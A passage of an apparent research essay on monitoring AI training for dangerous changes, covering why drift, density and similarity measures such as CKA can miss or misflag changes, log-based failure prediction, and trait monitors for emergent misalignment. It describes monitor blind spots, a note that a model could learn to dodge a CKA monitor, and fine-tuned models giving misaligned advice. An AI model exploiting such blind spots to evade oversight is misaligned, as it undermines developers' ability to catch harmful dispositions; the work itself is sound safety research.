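
These results show that large movements can contribute little to progress on the training task, but they don't measure whether those movements are dangerous. They also describe individual updates, whereas a monitor may compare checkpoints thousands of steps apart. Over that many steps, movement back and forth across a loss valley largely cancels, so the dominant directions may matter less.

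The prediction would be wrong if plain distance consistently ranked steps with a known dangerous change above harmless steps, across runs with different data and learning rates. The test would be fair only if nobody had chosen the dangerous change for its size.

### Prediction 2: different measurements rank the same changes differently

Le Lan and Dinh proved that an invertible change of coordinates can reverse which of two points has the lower density. Developers can describe a checkpoint by its weights, by its activations on a set of prompts, or by features that a second network has learned to extract from those activations. These descriptions contain different information, so there is less reason to expect them to rank checkpoints by density in the same order than if they differed only by an invertible change of coordinates.

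A neuron with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 outputs 3 × max(0, 2x). Changing the weights to 20 and 0.3 moves them a distance of 18.2 but leaves the output the same for every x. Changing only the outgoing weight, from 3 to −3, moves the weights by 6 but reverses the sign of every nonzero output. A monitor that compares weights would rank the first change as larger, while one that compares outputs would detect only the second.

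A monitor that compares activations can miss a new behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, because activations on prompts without that phrase may hardly change. Learned features can also miss new structure, because an extractor fitted to an early checkpoint may have no feature for something the model acquires later.

If the three rankings agreed closely across many runs, and for changes whose importance the researchers knew, that would refute this prediction.

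### Prediction 3: a better model of normal training need not be a better alarm

A designer might train a model on many normal runs to predict the next checkpoint, and raise an alarm when the prediction is wrong. Results on images suggest that more accurate predictions may not make this alarm better. Li and colleagues improved detection by deliberately making their Gaussian models fit worse. They also found that the training loss of a Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator, could fail badly at detecting unfamiliar images.

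Accurately predicting how checkpoints change may also not be enough to catch problems. If every earlier run produced a model that flatters its users, a perfect predictor of those runs would predict flattery at about the usual time, so the monitor would not flag it. With a cruder predictor that predicted no change in conversational style, the monitor would flag the flattery, along with many harmless changes in style.

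Researchers could test the prediction by building several monitors from the same measurements and ranking them twice, first by how well they predict normal runs they weren't trained on, and then by how well they detect a varied set of known dangers. The prediction is wrong if the two rankings consistently match.

### Prediction 4: directions that reveal one danger may not reveal another

The Mahalanobis distance did well in the example with three directions, but a language model has many thousands. Suppose the third direction is one of 1,000 quiet ones, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the dangerous change still affects only that one. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal step then averages 1,002, with a standard deviation of 45, and the dangerous change adds an average of 25. At a false positive rate of 2%, the monitor catches about 7% of dangerous steps, compared with 98%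 when there were three directions. To catch half of them, it would have to flag about 29% of normal steps, compared with fewer than one in 100,000 with three directions.

Someone who knew which quiet direction mattered could ignore the other 999 and catch nearly every dangerous step again. But a monitor that watched only that direction would catch a danger in a different quiet direction just 2% of the time, the same rate at which it flags normal steps. Li and colleagues found a milder version of this problem with images, where the feature directions that best revealed one novel dataset could hurt detection of others. By analogy, directions chosen to detect flattery may not reveal a hidden backdoor.

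This prediction would lose support if one fixed set of directions worked well on several unrelated dangers, and about as well as directions chosen separately for each. Researchers would have to choose the set without examples of all the dangers.

### Prediction 5: tests on large, obvious changes overstate performance

Vaze and colleagues found that unfamiliar classes are harder to detect when they resemble familiar ones. Training a model on blatantly harmful text would likewise be an easy test for a checkpoint monitor, because it probably changes much more than the harmful behaviour itself.

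In the example with 1,002 directions, the Mahalanobis monitor's detection rate falls steeply as changes get smaller. At a false positive rate of 2%, it detects nearly every change of size 2 in one quiet direction, but only about 54% of changes of size 1 and 7% of changes of size 0.5. A researcher who tested only changes of size 2 would report that the monitor is almost perfect.

This prediction is the easiest to test. Researchers can make a known change smaller, or mix it with more ordinary training, and repeat the measurement. The prediction is wrong if detection stays about as good even when the change is hard to distinguish by size from ordinary learning.

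### False alarms over a whole training run

Even a fairly accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms, because dangerous checkpoints are presumably rare. Suppose a run has 1,000 checkpoints, of which 5 are dangerous, and the monitor has a false positive rate of 2%. It raises about 20 false alarms (2% of 995) and at most 5 true ones, so no more than one alarm in five is correct. If it catches only 3 of the 5 dangerous checkpoints, about 13% of its alarms are correct. Even if the monitor caught all 5, its false positive rate would have to be below about 0.5% for true alarms to outnumber false ones.

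A high AUROC does not prevent false alarms from outnumbering detections. If the scores of normal and dangerous checkpoints follow Gaussian distributions of equal width and the AUROC is 0.98, the monitor catches about 4 of the 5 dangerous checkpoints at the same threshold, but it still raises the 20 false alarms.

### Advantages over image detectors

Whether 20 false alarms are too many depends on what developers can do with them. An image detector in a car has to give a result immediately, whereas developers can spend days investigating a checkpoint and stop the run in the meantime. Zhong and colleagues designed their tool for AI agents around this kind of follow-up. Over a long and expensive run, investigating 25 alarms could be worthwhile to find five real problems. But investigating alarms doesn't help with dangerous checkpoints that never trigger one.

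The tools for such investigations are also improving. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift at Anthropic towards using interpretability to catch misaligned behaviour during training and deployment and to trace its causes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that comparing each neuron of a further-trained model with the same neuron in its base version helps an auditor find hidden behaviours.

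Developers can also run two checkpoints on identical inputs, which removes a major source of variation. Suppose an activation has a standard deviation of 20 across prompts, but its change between checkpoints on the same prompt has a standard deviation of only 1. New structure raises the activation by 0.5 on average. If developers use a different set of 100 prompts for each checkpoint, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 2.8, too large to detect the increase. If they use the same 100 prompts for both, the standard error falls to 0.1, a fifth of the increase. Image detectors can't be tested this way, because nobody can show them a foggy scene again without the fog. However, using identical prompts doesn't separate dangerous changes from harmless drift, and it reveals only changes that appear on the chosen prompts.

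Developers can help make that separation by switching off the part of a model that has changed, or restoring its earlier weights, and checking whether a suspicious behaviour disappears. This kind of test, which has no equivalent for a photograph, shows what the change does rather than how unusual it looks.

The results of interventions can still mislead. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Adding it at four strengths steered the model towards four different tasks. Two other vectors each steered the model well towards one task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third. An intervention at one strength therefore doesn't show what a direction represents in the model.

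### Neurons as possible natural coordinates

The argument for prediction 2 is weaker if neural networks have natural coordinates, because a designer would then have a reason to prefer one description of a checkpoint over others. The main candidates for these coordinates are neurons, meaning the hidden units of a language model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. A network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron individually, so mixing neurons would generally change what it computes.

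Interpretability researchers had largely stopped using individual neurons as their unit of analysis because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. They therefore trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned features.

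In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread the evidence. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job, and about 7% had two related jobs. Cammarata calls the view a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

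Other results support the same conclusion. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. For instance, one neuron adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so its contribution is the same even though the inputs look unrelated.

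*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those subnetworks raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

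Natural coordinates could make monitoring much easier. If each of the 1,002 directions in the earlier example is a neuron, the monitor can check every neuron separately instead of adding up all their movements. A threshold of 3 standard deviations is too low, because on average 2.7 neurons exceed it at each normal step, and 93% of normal steps raise an alarm. Raising the threshold to about 4.3 lowers the false positive rate to 2%. The monitor then catches 77% of dangerous steps, compared with 7% for the Mahalanobis distance.

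This advantage depends on the change being concentrated in one neuron. If a change with the same total Mahalanobis size is spread evenly over 100 neurons, each moves by half a standard deviation, and the separate checks catch it about 3% of the time. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. Dangerous structure could be spread out in the same way.

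Detection also gets harder as the number of neurons grows. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If the monitor in the example had to check a million neurons, its threshold would have to rise to about 5.6 standard deviations, and it would catch only 27% of the concentrated changes.

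A neuron's role can also grow during training. Cammarata describes one that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself". A dangerous ability might begin as an extension of a neuron's existing role, so a monitor that looked only for newly active neurons would miss it.

Density would still be an unreliable score even if every coordinate were perfectly interpretable. Le Lan and Dinh point out that their construction still works when each coordinate corresponds to one meaningful variable, because stretching each axis unevenly is enough to change the densities. Using neurons as coordinates may make it easier to say what has changed, but a designer still has to decide which changes should raise an alarm.

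### A reference set that keeps moving

Monitoring training is also harder than detecting unfamiliar images partly because even normal training keeps moving away from its reference set. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) analyses a process that combines random steps with a steady pull towards a minimum. In high dimensions, the process wanders around the minimum at a nearly fixed distance. If the pull removes 1% of the remaining displacement at each step, that distance is about 7 times the length of a typical random step, and two checkpoints saved at widely separated times are about 10 step lengths apart. A distance-based monitor would measure this movement even though the model was learning nothing new.

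Another problem is that updating the reference set to follow the drift can hide a gradual change. Suppose a dangerous ability moves the third direction by 0.05 per step for ten steps, instead of by 0.5 all at once. Each movement is half the usual variation, so a comparison with the previous checkpoint will probably find nothing. A comparison across all ten steps captures the full 0.5, but ordinary variation over ten steps is about 0.32, so the change is only about 1.6 standard deviations. This resembles the result in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, where harmless drift and contamination can produce identical scores.

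Successive checkpoints are also far from independent. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein applied principal component analysis to a long random walk in very many dimensions. The share of variance in the kth component approaches

6/(π²k²)

so the first component contains about 61% of the variance and the second about 15%. Along each component the walk traces a smooth cosine curve, and along the second it turns back halfway through. An analyst could mistake that turn for a new stage of training, although every step was random. For a linear model trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the observed variances resembled those of a random walk with a steady drift.

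Because of this dependence, a long run provides much less evidence about normal variation than its number of checkpoints suggests. If 99% of a reading's deviation from its average carries over to the next checkpoint, 1,000 checkpoints give only about as good an estimate of that average as 5 independent ones would. A threshold set from one such run could be badly wrong for the next. False alarms would also tend to cluster, so the 20 expected in a run might all come from one or two harmless episodes.

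Separate runs would provide independent evidence, but large runs are expensive, and developers often change the data, architecture or learning rate between them. Twenty comparable runs, with one reading from each, can show variation in at most 19 independent directions. A Mahalanobis monitor that used 1,000 directions would have to rely on assumptions about the other 981. If the runs start from different random weights, neurons in the same position also don't correspond across runs, so developers would have to match them before comparing the runs neuron by neuron.

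## Tests of label-free signals on training runs with a known change

To test predictions about training monitors, researchers need training runs in which they know what changed and when. Runs on natural data rarely meet this requirement, so if a monitor raises no alarm, researchers can't tell whether nothing went wrong or the monitor missed a problem. They can instead generate the training images from chosen factors, as in some of the data sets that Locatello and colleagues used to compare finished models. Kakati used generated images in October 2026 to follow single training runs, and found that encoders lost part of what they had learned while most label-free signals improved.

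### Encoders that lost part of what they had learned

Kakati's images come from a simplified simulator of particle showers in a detector. Each image depends on three factors: the particle's energy and two numbers that set the shape of the shower. The simulator scatters points at random according to these factors, so two images with the same factors still differ in fine detail.

The encoder was a small vision transformer with 0.7 million parameters. It trained without labels under an objective called LeJEPA, which rewards similar outputs for paired images. Both images in a pair share all three factors, so the objective does not push the encoder to discard any of them. A second term in the loss, SIGReg, pushes the outputs towards a standard normal distribution.

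At each checkpoint, Kakati froze the encoder, fitted a linear readout of each factor on 4,000 images and scored it on 2,000 other images. "Readability" is the average R² of the three readouts, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, readability rose, then fell abruptly by 0.14 to 0.28 and never returned to its peak.

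All three factors became harder to read, but in the 13 declining runs that Kakati examined most closely, only one combination of them deteriorated. Two other independent combinations stayed almost perfectly readable. Across the whole study, 56 of 147 runs declined, and in 55 of those the encoder lost nearly the same combination.

Nonlinear readouts showed the same decline, though some untried readout might still recover the factors. A masked autoencoder (MAE) showed no decline in ten runs on the same images. The decline also disappeared when the shapes in each pair of images matched only partly. Kakati could not establish the cause of the decline.

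### Eleven signals during the decline

Kakati tracked the training loss, SIGReg, the standard deviation of the features and eight other feature statistics, including effective rank. Kakati aligned 25 declining runs at the onset of their decline and 10 other runs at epoch 100, close to the median onset. Eight of the eleven signals had better values in the declining runs than in the others at every checkpoint after the onset. Two gave mixed results, and only α-ReQ, which measures how quickly the feature spectrum falls off, had consistently worse values in the declining runs. The two groups had different mixes of settings, and SIGReg's result depended on the alignment, so the count of eight is less certain than the general pattern.

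A signal that rates a declining run well could still reveal the decline by moving abruptly. Kakati therefore applied three standard methods for detecting change points. One of them, CUSUM, adds up unusual changes and forgives small ones:

new sum = max(0, old sum + change − 0.5)

The changes are measured in units of their usual variation. For example, changes of 0.2, 2.5 and 2.0 give sums of 0, 2.0 and 3.5, so a threshold of 3 would raise an alarm at the third checkpoint. A second sum tracks changes in the other direction. Kakati set each threshold 10% above the highest value in control runs that did not decline, and counted an alarm as timely if it came within ten epochs of the onset.

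The best pairings of signal and method caught 9 of 26 declines in time. SIGReg did so with false alarms in 2 of the 13 runs without a decline, while an estimate of the features' intrinsic dimension gave false alarms in 6 or 7. Effective rank caught at most 6 declines and the loss at most 4. These figures are optimistic because Kakati picked the best of more than 100 combinations after seeing the results, whereas someone monitoring a new run would have to choose one beforehand.

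Developers also use such signals to decide which checkpoint to keep. In all 28 declining runs of this comparison, the lowest loss and the highest effective rank both occurred at or after the point where the decline began. Choosing a checkpoint by either signal gave readability a median of 0.21 below that of the best checkpoint, the same as keeping the last one. Choosing by α-ReQ lost little readability in these runs because it tends to select early checkpoints, but in runs without a decline it lost a median of 0.029, compared with 0.0006 for keeping the last checkpoint.

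Earlier studies mostly validated these signals by comparing different trained models, which is a separate task from detecting that one run has lost something, so the results don't contradict each other. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) gives another example with known factors, using networks trained on tasks about the positions of cities. The relationship between the loss, task performance and the readability of the cities' coordinates varied by task. The overall layout of the representation formed within the first few checkpoints and then hardly changed, although accuracy kept rising, so tracking the layout would have revealed little of the later improvement.

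### Why effective rank can rise

RankMe, a common measure of effective rank, starts from the singular values of the features, which measure how strongly the features extend in each direction. It divides each singular value by their total to get shares pᵢ, and computes

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Suppose a network's features have singular values of 10, 1 and 1. Their shares of the total are 0.83, 0.08 and 0.08, and the effective rank is 1.76. If the first value falls to 4, the shares become 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, and the effective rank rises to 2.38. It rises because the features are spread more evenly, even though the strongest direction has weakened and no direction has strengthened.

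Something similar happened in Kakati's runs. The average feature vector, which RankMe does not subtract, was the largest direction in the spectrum, and its share fell during the decline. This can't fully explain the rise in effective rank, which still occurred in 11 of 13 declining runs after Kakati subtracted the average. More generally, effective rank doesn't depend on what the features encode. It is a test for collapse, and these encoders did not collapse.

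### A successful alarm that used the factors

Another of the eleven signals, LiDAR, did well only because of a mistake in how its inputs were grouped. LiDAR computes an effective rank from the differences between groups of inputs, after discounting the variation within each group. The images in each group should be made like a training pair, with the same three factors but different grain. In Kakati's first evaluation, the images in a group had the same energy, but each had a newly drawn shape.

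With these accidental groups, two of the change-point methods caught 23 to 25 of the 26 declines in time, with at most one false alarm in 13 runs, but the same methods caught at most one decline with the correct groups. The accidental groups differed mainly in energy, so the strongest direction in LiDAR's spectrum followed energy. As energy became harder to read, that direction weakened, the spectrum became more even and LiDAR rose.

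Building such groups requires knowing which factor is energy and varying the others separately, which is impossible in an ordinary training run. The alarm also responded to one kind of damage but not another, as prediction 4 would suggest. Kakati added noise to the features of 21 runs that had not declined. Noise along the direction used to read energy set off timely alarms in 12 to 14 of them, while noise along the direction for shape set off none. Because LiDAR rose, anyone using it as a quality score would also have mistaken the decline for progress.

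The study covers one image generator, very small encoders and a reduced version of the LeJEPA recipe. When Kakati raised the weight of SIGReg to the value that LeJEPA's developers recommend, only three of ten runs declined. Kakati tried only three change-point methods, so others might do better. Most importantly for safety, the encoders lost structure, whereas developers mainly fear that a model will gain it. A gain might be easier to notice, for instance if it added a new direction to the features, but a useful new ability could also add one.

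### Do similarity measures respond to changes that matter?

Effective rank describes one checkpoint at a time. For drift between two checkpoints, researchers have several measures that compare networks' activations on the same inputs. The most popular is centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, it records how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs, and it then measures how well the two records agree. Its linear version is

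CKA(A, B) = ‖ABᵀ‖² / (‖AAᵀ‖ × ‖BBᵀ‖)

where A and B are the centred activations, with a row for each neuron and a column for each input, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two networks relate the inputs to one another in the same way. Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA) instead averages the correlations between matched directions. The orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference.

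*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) tested whether these measures respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore changes that don't. It used copies of the language model BERT trained from different random starting points. These copies behave alike on ordinary text, so a good measure should rate them as similar. PWCCA failed this test because it rated the seventh layers of two copies as less similar to each other than the seventh layer of one copy was to any other layer of that copy.

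CKA failed the opposite test. The researchers deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, until the measured change exceeded the usual difference between two copies. The table shows how much they had deleted by that point under each measure. Accuracy is that of a linear probe that classifies the sentiment of sentences. It was 80% before any deletion, and guessing would give 50%.

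| Measure | Components deleted before the change stood out | Accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA misses so much because the largest directions dominate it. Suppose activations have singular values of 10, 3, 3 and 3, and training erases the last three directions. CKA between the old and new activations is still 0.99. The squared Procrustes distance, after scaling both sets to the same size, is 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 2, which is much easier to notice. This supports prediction 1, that the size of a change mostly reflects whatever varies most. But the strength of this effect depends on the measure, and it is weaker for Procrustes distance than for CKA.

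Ding and colleagues then compared many networks with the most accurate one in each group. They calculated the rank correlation between a network's distance from the most accurate one and its shortfall in accuracy. A correlation of 1 means that larger distances always go with larger shortfalls.

| What varied between networks | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
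| Starting weights and layer | Sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Starting weights and deleted components | Sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Finetuning seed | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and finetuning seeds | Problems with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and finetuning seeds | Problems with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

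The third row is encouraging for monitoring. Its networks performed similarly on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy on the misleading pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three measures partly tracked this difference using activations on ordinary pairs alone. In the last two rows, the measures barely tracked the differences in behaviour, possibly because accuracy varied less.

Successive checkpoints of one run start from the same weights, so for a monitor, PWCCA's problems with differing random starting weights should matter less than CKA's insensitivity to low-variance directions.

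CKA can also respond strongly to a change with no effect on behaviour. Suppose training shifts the activations for one group of inputs a long way in a direction that the next layer ignores. The network's outputs stay the same. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that as the shift grows, CKA between the old and new activations approaches

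[ρ / (1 − ρ)] × (‖m‖² / average ‖x‖²) × √D

Here ρ is the share of inputs in the smaller group, m is that group's original mean activation, x is any original activation, and D is the effective number of dimensions. If the group is a single input out of 10,000, with an activation of ordinary length, and D is 25, the limit is 0.0005. One outlier can therefore make two otherwise identical sets of activations look unrelated, though in the researchers' experiments it had to be moved very far. Shifting the activations of a whole class of CIFAR-10 images lowered CKA much faster, even though the same linear classifier still classified both versions with over 90% accuracy.

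Davari and colleagues also trained a network to produce chosen CKA values between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. They could make all the layers look alike or all look different, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to about 85.5%. They also made the grid of CKA values resemble a Christmas tree and a carrot. Ordinary training doesn't target CKA values, and the researchers note that many applications may never encounter these transformations. But a model trained to avoid triggering a CKA monitor could probably learn to do so without becoming safer.

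Later comparisons have not found a measure that works everywhere. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) ran six tests of 24 measures on graph, language and vision networks. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. One test checked whether measures could group networks by how much they had learned to rely on a planted shortcut, which resembles the problem of finding a hidden disposition. In one comparison, CKA scored a perfect 1.00 on an image classifier but 0.38 on BERT, where no measure exceeded 0.64.

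Two studies bear on prediction 2, that different measurements rank the same changes differently. *When Does Synthetic Relational Data Teach Models to Use Relations?* (2026) compared models pretrained on different data. Two of them had fairly similar weights, but one of these two was the biggest outlier by CKA in the later layers. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) followed image networks through a sequence of tasks. In most of their layers, CKA was 0.87–0.97 between neighbouring checkpoints and still about 0.68–0.80 with 19 tasks in between. Over the same gaps, the correlation between a given image's activations at the two checkpoints fell substantially. CKA ignores rotations of the whole representation and this correlation does not, so a monitor using CKA would report much less drift than one using the correlation. Neither study shows which measurement would better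 reveal a dangerous change.

According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), the usual CKA estimate can be too high when the sample is small, which would make a monitor with few prompts underestimate drift. A corrected estimator removes this bias.

### Predicting training failures from logs

Many developers watch only the training log, which records loss, reward and gradient size. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested in November whether language models could use such logs to predict that a run would fail. The known change is the failure itself, which eventually appears in the log as a reward collapse, a lasting jump in the loss, invalid numbers or a sudden rise in KL divergence. The researchers matched each of 100 failed runs with two healthy runs from the same source.

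Each monitor received a section of the log that covered 10% of the planned training and ended 2%, 5% or 10% of the planned training before the failure. The language models also received a description of the run. Boosted trees, a standard statistical method, used numerical features of the curves. LC-PFN, a network trained to extrapolate learning curves, rated a run as risky if it forecast that the run would deteriorate. The table gives the AUROCs.

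| Monitor | 2% before failure | 5% before | 10% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Boosted trees | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| LC-PFN | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The language models did about as well as the trees. Adding their failure probabilities to the numerical features raised the AUROC by 0.013 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.018 for Claude Opus 5, and both confidence intervals included zero. The non-numerical information the models read may have misled them. In a sample of 90 alarms, they cited the run's configuration in 77% of false alarms but only 50% of correct early alarms.

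LC-PFN's result fits prediction 3, that a better model of normal training is not necessarily a better alarm. In the main forecasting test, LC-PFN predicted pretraining loss curves as accurately as GPT-5.6 Sol but could not tell failing runs from healthy ones. The fit is imperfect because LC-PFN's alarm was raised when it forecast trouble, not when its forecast turned out to be wrong.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the monitors as developers might use them, checking each run up to four times and allowing about one false alarm for every five healthy runs. The trees caught 41% of failures, GPT-5.6 Sol 36% and Claude Opus 5 29%. A simple rule based on gradient size caught 30%. A threshold on KL divergence caught 51%, but 38 of the 100 failures had been labelled by a KL criterion, so that result partly reflects the labelling method.

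The trees raised 41 correct alarms and about 41 false ones, the latter among the test's 200 healthy runs. Stopping every run at its first alarm would have saved the equivalent of about 20 full runs on the failures and cut off about 34 runs' worth of healthy training. Failures made up a third of this sample. If only one run in 20 failed, about one alarm in ten would be correct.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that scalar logs alone may give little warning, and suggest also looking at data, outputs, gradients and checkpoints. Their test was easier than the safety problem in one respect, because every failure eventually appeared in the log, while a harmful disposition might never appear there.

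## Tests of checkpoint monitors during harmful fine-tuning

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that finetuning a model on a narrow task, such as 6,000 coding requests with insecure answers, makes it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. Researchers can measure when this harmful disposition appears.

### A dangerous change that researchers can date

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after finetuning GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects. For example, after training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned, so extra training alone doesn't explain the effect. The researchers suggest that a model learns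 many personas from its original training data, some of them malicious. Strengthening a malicious persona lowers the training loss by making bad advice more likely, but it also affects answers on other subjects.

To find out when misalignment begins, researchers ask each checkpoint the same open-ended questions and have another language model judge the answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, did this for 12 open models finetuned on insecure code. Only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their runs. The affected models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. This may be one reason why training loss gives poor warning of misalignment, since most of the learning that lowers the loss is over by then.

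### Seven directions chosen in advance

Fine-tuning on harmful advice can misalign much smaller models, and Nghiem and colleagues used it to test their trait monitor on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The monitor tracks honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy (flattery), power-seeking and confidence.

To find the direction for a trait, the researchers gave the original model instructions that expressed the trait and others that contradicted it, and asked 30 questions under each instruction. If h⁺ and h⁻ are the average activations in the two cases, the direction is

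d = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

and the drift along it at checkpoint k is

Δs = (hₖ − h₀) · d

where h₀ and hₖ are the model's average activations on neutral prompts before finetuning and at the checkpoint. Suppose there are only two activations, with h⁺ = (4, 1) and h⁻ = (1, 5). The difference is (3, −4), which has length 5, so d is (0.6, −0.8). If training moves the average activation by (2, −1), the drift along the trait is 2.0. A movement of (4, 3) is more than twice as long but produces no drift along the trait at all.

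The directions come from the original model and stay fixed, so the same measurement applies to every checkpoint. Such directions may also stay meaningful over much longer training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona directions from a language model's early checkpoints could still steer its behaviour once all later training was complete.

Nghiem and colleagues finetuned the models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They calibrated the monitor on runs with four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, ordinary mathematics, and a mostly harmless mixture that included some harmful requests. For each model they fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict from the seven drifts what share of answers were misaligned.

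They then tested the monitor on three other datasets, which contained risky financial advice, subtle misinformation and number sequences with sinister associations. With three runs for each model and dataset, and 13 checkpoints in each run, this gave 468 held-out checkpoints. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its usable answers to 72 questions were misaligned, and 217 checkpoints met this definition. The monitor raised an alarm if it predicted that more than 6% of answers would be misaligned. When all 72 answers are usable, a checkpoint with four misaligned answers counts as safe and one with five counts as dangerous, so a single answer can change the label.

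### How the monitors compared

The trait monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones. All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous. The table compares this monitor with others that used different measurements.

| What the monitor measured | What determined the measurement | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---|---|
| Seven chosen traits | The researchers' idea of misalignment | 1.8% |
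| One "evil" persona direction | The researchers' idea of a malicious character | 3.7% |
| Seven principal components | The directions in which activations moved most during calibration | 18.0% |
| Size of activation drift | Movement in any direction | 24.0% |
| Learned sparse features | Patterns in the original model's activations | 31.8% |
| Seven unrelated concepts | Humour, formality, warmth and similar qualities | 36.9% |
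| Seven random directions | Chance | 43.9% |
| Training loss | The finetuning task | 47.0% |

All of these results relied on some supervision. In every row, the researchers used calibration runs with measured misalignment to learn how the measurement relates to danger. Even the monitor for the size of activation drift needed these labels to determine how much drift was too much. *Watch the Weights* (2025) comes closer to an unsupervised monitor, with a method that takes its directions from the weight changes themselves.

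The persona row adapts earlier work on "persona vectors". *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that this work found a strong correlation between how far finetuning moves a model along such a vector and how strongly the model shows the corresponding trait. Nghiem and colleagues built an "evil" vector by comparing activations during evil and helpful responses. Their monitor missed only 8 dangerous checkpoints but flagged 25.5% of the safe ones. Replacing linear regression with a random forest lowered the false alarm rate to 8.4% but raised the miss rate to 14.7%.

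Persona directions helped cause broad misalignment in at least one experiment. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing a small set of these directions from the activations throughout finetuning prevented the misalignment, while removing the same number of random directions left 27.5% of answers misaligned.

Learned features may do worse because most of the features that change have little to do with danger. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examined the features that shifted most when harmful fine-tuning made models misaligned. Most concerned things such as prompt structure, conversation format and particular tokens. This agrees with prediction 1, that the size of a change mostly reflects ordinary training.

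### Harmless training can also cause large drift

In the trait monitor's calibration runs, one axis explained 78.6% of the variation in drift across the seven traits. Models that moved along it became less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking. But harmless training could also move a model this way. In Llama and Gemma, training on ordinary mathematics caused drift in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, though by a different distance.

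Distance along the main axis was also not always enough to predict the rate of misaligned answers. Two Llama runs ended equally far along it, but the one trained on insecure code gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the one trained on misinformation gave 29.2%. The two runs differed in the rest of their seven-trait profiles.

To test harmless drift more directly, Nghiem and colleagues took a dataset of reckless advice about extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each prompt. They finetuned every model on each version, for a total of 24 runs. After finetuning on the reckless version, 7.4–26.4% of answers were misaligned, depending on the model, compared with less than 0.5% after finetuning on the safe version.

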